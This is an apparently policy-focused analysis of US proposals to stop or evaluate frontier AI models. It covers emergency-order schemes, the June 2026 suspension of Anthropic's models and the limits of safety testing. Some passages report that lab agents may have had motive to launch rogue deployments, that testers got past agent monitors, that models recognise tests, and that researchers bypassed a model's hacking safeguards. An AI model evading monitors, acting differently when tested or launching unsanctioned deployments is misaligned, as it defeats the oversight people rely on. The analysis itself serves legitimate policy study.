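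The second definition is broad. Leading models already outperform most people at many tasks in software, mathematics and cybersecurity, so a court could decide that some products now on sale are superintelligent. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and the definition in that text might be narrower. If the sponsors want to prohibit only systems that people cannot control, the first definition is closer to their purpose, though testing a model for the ability to overthrow a government would be difficult.

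Before this bill, Sanders had tried to slow AI by limiting its physical infrastructure. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. A data center under construction is much easier to find than a forbidden training run. But the moratorium would hold back ordinary uses of AI, and it would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model with the chips it already had.

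Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said that Amodei's September plan "doesn't go nearly far enough". He called for a ban on self-improving AI, and for civil liability and criminal penalties for companies whose AI does illegal things (ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

Amodei and Khanna may disagree less about self-improvement than they seem to. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". If Khanna wants to ban only that, they mostly disagree about how to prevent it. But if he wants to forbid developers from using AI at all to build better AI, the ban would outlaw the way Anthropic already writes most of its code.

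Amodei and Khanna differ more clearly on liability. Amodei would make companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Khanna's criminal penalties would frighten executives far more than damages would, but he did not explain what prosecutors would have to prove. A developer that knowingly ran a dangerous test is very different from one whose agent did something nobody could have expected.

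### Researchers who find the waiting period too weak

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's proposals would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in them "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

He slightly overstates this, because regulators with the blocking power in the second principle could stop a training run, and strict thresholds under the fifth could delay development for months. His criticism of the waiting period itself is much stronger. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. With a delay of 45 days per model, as in the example above, gaining one year would take eight generations. Most of the extra time Amodei wants would therefore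 have to come from the thresholds, the least developed part of his outline.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, also object to the thresholds. They argue that approving models one at a time cannot work because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Under such a system, they say, companies could continue developing AI dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

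If they are right, a waiting period has an advantage over a safety test because it gives people time even if no one has spotted a danger. But people would have less reason to believe the danger had passed when the wait ended than when a system passed a test. A ban avoids that problem, but officials would still need some test to tell which systems it covered.

Other opponents have given up on persuading Anthropic. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, according to Nolan.

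### Amodei's reasons against a pause, and the replies

Amodei regards a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

The first reason is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most. A year's pause could use up all of it, while a delay of 45 days per model would take at least four generations to use up six months. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips to stop the lead from shrinking. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, particularly because pushing the frontier forward is harder than following close behind. But Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6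 Astra on one index, which suggests a smaller lead.

This reason has much less force against a pause that includes China. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Amodei has partly answered. In February he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause on similar terms (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). But slowing down is less than the indefinite pause Mowshowitz asked about, and Amodei doubts that anyone could easily detect secret violations. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Without such agreements, Amodei's objection would apply in full to an American ban.

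On the benefits of AI, Rodriguez replies that a pause at the frontier would leave today's models in use, and that people have barely begun to exploit them. This is persuasive for much of business and education, but less so for medicine. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, says AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, the cures would probably require better models than today's, and more people would die with each year of delay.

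The third reason is the hardest to assess. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be done, or how he would find out that he was wrong. He may not be able to find out from tests. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra could recognise about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even though the testers had said that they could not determine whether it was safe.

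Amodei also argues that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. That is a good argument for slowing down now, but it could also support a pause, since researchers would learn more from the same models if they had longer to study them.

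The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, takes a more cautious position than either side. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but are less sure how much this will accelerate progress or how dangerous it will be. They recommend that the government prepare now by setting thresholds for severe risk. If AI crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. This might cost less than a waiting period, but only very large incentives would influence a company that thought it was about to overtake its rivals.

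A narrower condition on training may have a better chance in Congress than any of these plans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests requiring developers to secure their model weights against theft by the Chinese government before they train more powerful models. Legislators who want to beat China and those who want to slow AI down could both vote for it.

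## Who should be able to stop a model, and on what evidence

A government that can stop an AI model quickly could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, or could stop a safe model by mistake. If it must first prove that a catastrophe is near, it may act too late. The federal proposals differ widely in how they balance these risks. Lawmakers can also learn from a precedent in June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic's most advanced models offline without any law written for the purpose.

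### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both products on 9 June. They run on the same model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

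Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two powers. The first, from a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, from export regulations, lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

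Lutnick's stated reason was the danger from foreign military intelligence. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026) that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

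Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new model releases. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but officials had the Amazon report and could easily have repeated them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

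The legal basis was also doubtful. Users of Fable 5 send it questions and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

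The government could argue that access to a model amounts to an export because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, though this would not obviously justify a ban on all foreign access.

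No court ruled on the question before the suspension ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. The 2018 statute exempts export control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, though security experts thought this might be impossible. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

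By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on releasing current and future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The government had therefore used the suspension of two products to obtain promises about later ones, though no AI statute required such promises.

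### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first. The administration never issued a formal order against the company. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

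OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It gave access to 20 partners, and the government approved access "customer by customer", according to a Sam Altman memo quoted by Quartz (2026). OpenAI said in its launch announcement that this should not become the long-term default. After CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted." That was formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Trump's June executive order. A company that refused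 to join that voluntary scheme would take a serious commercial risk.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using an older power to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. In mid-October the FTC sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Asianet Newsable, *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*).

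The FTC can act against deception and also against unfair practices, such as failing to take reasonable care of consumers' data. It can ask a court to stop an unfair practice, but generally has to show that the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury. That is easier to show for a product that has already broken into someone's website than for a dangerous model that only its developer's staff can use. Still, the commission can compel companies to hand over evidence, a power the White House accord does not give anyone.

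### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace improvised measures with a procedure for the worst cases. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, this would work as follows:

1. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary issues a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for that.
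2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. Each renewal, for up to another 90 days, needs a new finding.
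4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Before the final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A suspension as long as June's could begin and end before the developer could challenge it in court on any other grounds. The hearing would be some protection, but the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer. Lutnick would at least have had to send Congress a copy of his order and its preliminary basis within three days.

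The evidence rules have a gap too. Before making a final finding, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department had published. If it had published none, the Secretary would not need an assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods by a set date.

The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to stop such restrictions. But the prohibition depends on the reason for the restriction. A future Secretary could repeat June's export controls, cite foreign military intelligence again and argue that the prohibition did not apply. The developer would then have to persuade a court that fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. So officials might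 have more freedom to act outside the bill's procedure when they described a danger as less serious.

### One finding under each scheme

Suppose a developer has finished but not released a model, and its staff are already using it. An outside evaluator finds that, despite its safeguards, the model could give serious help to a biological attack within months. Nobody knows of an actual plot, but an employee could misuse the model or a thief could steal its weights. Assume also that the evaluator is right and the developer is large enough for every scheme to cover it.

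| Scheme | Who could stop the model | What they would have to find | Time allowed | Does it cover internal use? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Only the developer | No standard for stopping a model | Up to 30 days of government access before release | No | None needed |
| June export controls | Commerce Secretary | A national security need, or an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Immediate effect, no fixed end | Only access by foreign nationals | Lawsuit on limited grounds |
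| White House accord | The developer, overseen by its board | The company's own standard | No deadline for a decision | Partly, through monitoring during training | None needed |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | No standard for stopping a model | Regular assessments; a deadline for tests before release | Assessors examine it but cannot stop it | None needed |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, or a court at its request | Significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards | Not fixed | Not in the listed remedies | Court review in some versions |
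| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent catastrophe that no alternative would prevent | Evaluator reports within 72 hours | Yes | Presumably to a higher court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluator reports within 72 hours; orders last 45 days, then 90 | Yes | Hearing, then court review of a final order |
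| Amodei's November principles | Regulators | An unacceptable risk | Not specified | Yes, and training | Not specified |

Under three of these schemes, the developer would decide. The executive order would not cover the model unless it was also very good at hacking. Under the accord, the evaluator would report the finding to a board committee, and the government might never learn of it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the finding would reach CAISI, which could warn policymakers, but they would need some other power to act on it.

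That power might well be export controls again. Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so a biological danger would suit such letters better than June's software flaws did. But the developer's American employees could still use the model, and one of them might be the attacker.

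The remedies in Anthropic's June framework would not stop staff from using the model, and its October draft would stop them only if the danger was imminent. Amodei's November principles would avoid both problems by letting regulators stop internal use as soon as they judged the risk unacceptable. However, the principles are the least complete of the proposals, with no definition of "unacceptable" and no appeal procedure.

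### How much depends on "imminent"

If intelligence officers discovered a group trying to get hold of the model for an attack, officials could probably act under either Anthropic's draft or the FRONTIER Act. Without a known plot, whether they could act would depend almost entirely on what "imminent" means.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because "present" describes the risk rather than the attack, a risk can qualify now even if the attack is months away. The developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, because every finished model with a catastrophic risk would qualify.

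A court would have to settle this. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the Secretary could expect some deference on the facts but not on the meaning of "imminent". Until the court ruled, the Secretary's order could keep the model switched off under the FRONTIER Act, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the developer keep using it.

If the court chose the narrower meaning, the developer could reject the evaluator's advice and keep using the model. Lori Trahan's November outline would work better in this case, because officials could order stronger safeguards without showing that an attack was near.

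Requiring harm to be imminent before officials can stop a model works better for some dangers than others. If an AI agent is already hacking into a power company, officials can often limit the damage by switching it off. But once a model has told someone how to make a dangerous virus, switching it off does not remove that person's knowledge. For biological weapons, the best time to act is before anyone has asked, when it is hardest to call an attack imminent. Congress could instead let officials act if the risk is serious and waiting would probably make the harm much harder to prevent.

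### What aircraft grounding suggests

The FAA can issue an order without going to court first if it believes a safety emergency requires immediate action. In 2019, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the plane's second crash, and the planes did not carry passengers again in the United States until the end of 2020.

The same case shows that a strong power does not guarantee early action. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the legal authority to ground the planes, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software and did not act until after another crash. A Secretary of Commerce under pressure to stay ahead of China might be just as slow.

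Aviation law also provides a much faster check than the FRONTIER Act in some cases. If the FAA suspends an airline's certificate on emergency grounds, the airline has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review the claim of an emergency. The board must answer within five days. The FAA can still act first, but the airline doesn't have to wait 45 days for an outsider to review that claim.

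An important advantage of going to court first is that officials have to convince someone outside the administration before they do any damage. This can be quick, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. But judges have no laboratory of their own, and Anthropic's draft would make them decide difficult technical questions afresh while the model kept running. For a possible catastrophe, an agency order followed by court review within about a week seems better, because a mistaken delay could kill many people, while a mistaken order would set the developer back several days.

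The harm from wrongly suspending a model also depends on how many people already rely on it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost access in June. Suspending an unreleased model would delay the developer's research but wouldn't interrupt any customer's work. This is a good reason for a lower standard of evidence before release, though Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act apply the same emergency test at both stages.

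### The danger of political misuse

The June suspension gives plenty of evidence to people who fear abuse of such a power. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court over the ban when Commerce acted in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restrictions and said events were proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, points out that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before its launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

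Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." He confirmed that Commerce had not conducted an interagency review and said the law did not require one. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment was sound.

The request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about models' hacking skills as well as about Anthropic. On 15 June, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable skills, but news of the request broke ten days later. Still, officials treated the two developers very differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Lutnick, in his letter, threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" after it had released its models.

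The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies every time someone finds a vulnerability. This concern is a good reason to require strong evidence before officials use such a power. It is a weak argument against a statute, because the administration took two models offline without a statute, using a private letter and a doubtful reading of export law. A statute that set published standards and barred officials from stopping models by other means would leave an official with a grudge less discretion than officials had in June.

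War on the Rocks, a national security publication, draws this conclusion in arguing for a statutory AI security agency with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture. ARI likewise wants a clearly defined procedure for pausing a model. Trahan objected at the time that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. A law that let officials choose their targets freely could produce the same result, so it would be worth keeping the requirement in Anthropic's June framework to treat equally capable models alike.

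Making the agency independent of the president would be difficult. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will, overturning 90 years of precedent, according to Lau and colleagues. The leaders of a new AI agency with similar powers would probably be no better protected. This strengthens the case for a quick hearing before a federal judge, whom the president cannot dismiss.

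A president could also misuse the power by leaving it unused to protect a friendly developer. That is harder to prove, and a court that reviews only orders would never consider it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, and an evaluator's warning goes to the Secretary only "for consideration". The Secretary could ignore the warning even if the bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security thought it was correct. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each warning in writing within a few days and send a copy to the relevant committees, so that refusing to act would also leave a record.

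## Whether tests and independent evaluators can carry a law

Every power to stop a model, and many of the proposed fines, would depend on someone judging how dangerous the model is. Test results can already support some of these decisions, especially when they show a model doing something harmful. They are much weaker evidence that a model is safe, and few people outside the developers have the skill and access to run the tests.

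### Cyberattacks

Hacking is the easiest of the main risks to test, because an attack on a practice system either works or fails. Evaluators give a model software with hidden flaws, or a simulated company network, and see how far it gets. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a preview version of Mythos could carry out a network attack from start to finish, but assumed that at first this would threaten only weakly defended networks.

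Specialists broadly agree that AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous, but they disagree about how much. The increase is hard to measure partly because some tests are now too easy for the best models. OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so that benchmark cannot show whether the next model is better. A perfect score is also weak evidence of how the model would do against a real bank whose staff are watching for intruders.

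OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability is "Critical". A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI used automated benchmarks and experts' assessments to decide whether Astra qualified. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out that Astra did. By the September release, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

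A finding that tests "cannot rule out" a danger is a good enough reason for a cautious company to add safeguards. In court, its effect would depend on who had the burden of proof, which matters more when the tests are weaker. Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department prove an imminent danger, so the department would probably lose. If a law instead made the developer prove that its safeguards were adequate, the developer might lose on the same evidence.

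### Biological weapons

Nobody can responsibly run the most direct test of biological risk, which would be to see whether a model helped someone make a weapon. Evaluators use substitutes, many of them closed questions that a computer can mark. Such questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

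Such tests make it easy to compare models, but they mostly measure knowledge, and someone who knows how to grow a virus may still fail in the laboratory. Epoch AI found that developers disclosed too little about their other biological tests for readers to interpret the results.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that wrote one of the most common tests, is trying to close this gap. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a shift from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully adds to people's ability to do harm. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model beat all previously tested models on three of four knowledge benchmarks. A version without safeguards also set a record on a practical task related to misuse, though SecureBio thought a malicious person would find the method inconvenient.

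A regulator would find it hard to base a decision on that result. It shows that the model is more capable than earlier ones, but not whether the chance of a deadly attack has risen from one in a million to two in a million, or from 1% to 5%. Comparing benefits with catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act would require at least a rough idea of which.

### Loss of control

To assess the risk of loss of control, evaluators have to ask both whether a model could escape its developer's control and whether it would try. METR, the nonprofit that measured Anthropic's speed of progress, attempted this in February and March 2026 with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says it had access to the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the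 ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge.

The breach of Hugging Face a few months later suggests that this was a sound judgement. But loss of control has no accepted measure, as Khan points out, so another evaluator might have judged differently.

Evaluators can test some safeguards more directly. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, an employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times, according to METR's *Updates*.

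Models' growing ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem. The Greek news site LiFO reported that in 2025 Anthropic saw signs of this in about 13% of automated scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, Astra could recognise tests about half the time, though the two figures probably come from different tests. A model that recognises a test tends to follow its own rules more strictly, so the test may understate how badly it would behave in real use.

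Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warns that developers are losing the ability to learn how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, though, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there is fairly strong evidence current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. Both could be right, since Mallen is describing today's models and Selsam is worried about where testing is heading.

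This makes a failed test stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model tries to disable its monitoring during a test, that is a good reason to hold it back, even if the developer objects that the scenario was artificial. If the model behaves perfectly, it may be safe or may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable. It would therefore be safer for a law to use these tests to restrict models than to certify them, which is a problem for Hassabis's plan to let models onto the market once they pass.

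### Automated research

METR's best-known measurement is the length of the tasks that AI can complete by itself. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. But METR now reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Mythos was already close to the limit of what its tests could measure.

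An alternative is to measure how fast a company is improving its models. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR used benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

McCandlish also defended the company's heavy redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but it hardly justifies keeping them from a regulator, which could check the analysis on secure computers without telling competitors.

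Even a perfect measure of speed would not show how dangerous the acceleration was, but an outsider can judge whether a developer's argument is sound without measuring the danger. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR expected the company to revise the public version. A law could require this kind of review now, and make developers correct or withdraw safety claims they cannot support.

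### Too few testers and too little time

CAISI, on which OpenAI's proposal depends, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. A House bill to establish CAISI in law would double its funding, though Jay Obernolte thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its British counterpart, AISI, has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one.

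CAISI has some excellent people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence over June's restrictions on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, and it has no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. It adds that some people think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. The administration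 has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Private evaluators are scarce too. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it is struggling to hire enough researchers. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the developers employ most of the people who could do the work.

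Existing evaluators often have to rush. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

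Deeper reviews can arrive too late to affect a release. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, and it released Fable 5.2 four days after the second review.

A rough calculation shows how much capacity a testing law might need. Suppose five developers each release six important models a year, and each model needs 20 business days of testing in each of the four risk areas. That makes 120 evaluations. A team working 240 days a year could do 12 of them, so the country would need ten teams. If each team had eight people, at $500,000 a person for pay and overheads, the teams would cost $40 million a year before computing costs.

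CAISI could not pay for that now, but it could with the $100 million Obernolte has in mind. Finding 80 specialists the developers have not already hired would be harder. Releases also come in clusters, so ten teams might sometimes be too few.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than any other frontier developer in letting outsiders work inside the company. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards inside Anthropic. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

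METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. It can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may publicly state whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

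Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision, because banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people will not have time to look at everything, so Krell's objection is a stronger reason not to treat METR's silence on a subject as reassurance than it is to doubt the problems they do find.

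Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC reports that one of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a law could reduce that fear by defining what staff may tell an evaluator and protecting those who share it.

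### The reported conflicts of interest

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that they would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design products based on Anthropic's Claude models. An evaluator that earns money from Claude has a reason not to find serious problems with it.

More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture. They argued that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the developers they examine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

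Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* misdescribes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion. Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its work, citing the work's urgency, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

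The charges against METR are harder to verify. The American Conservative reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's list of supporters includes neither of the grant-maker's names, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, whose original donors outsiders cannot easily trace. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR was then a project.

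The writer Kevin Bass goes further, claiming that Anthropic shares the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave to charity indirectly help fund METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the organisation did not receive them. These replies don't rule out that other money from Moskovitz reached METR.

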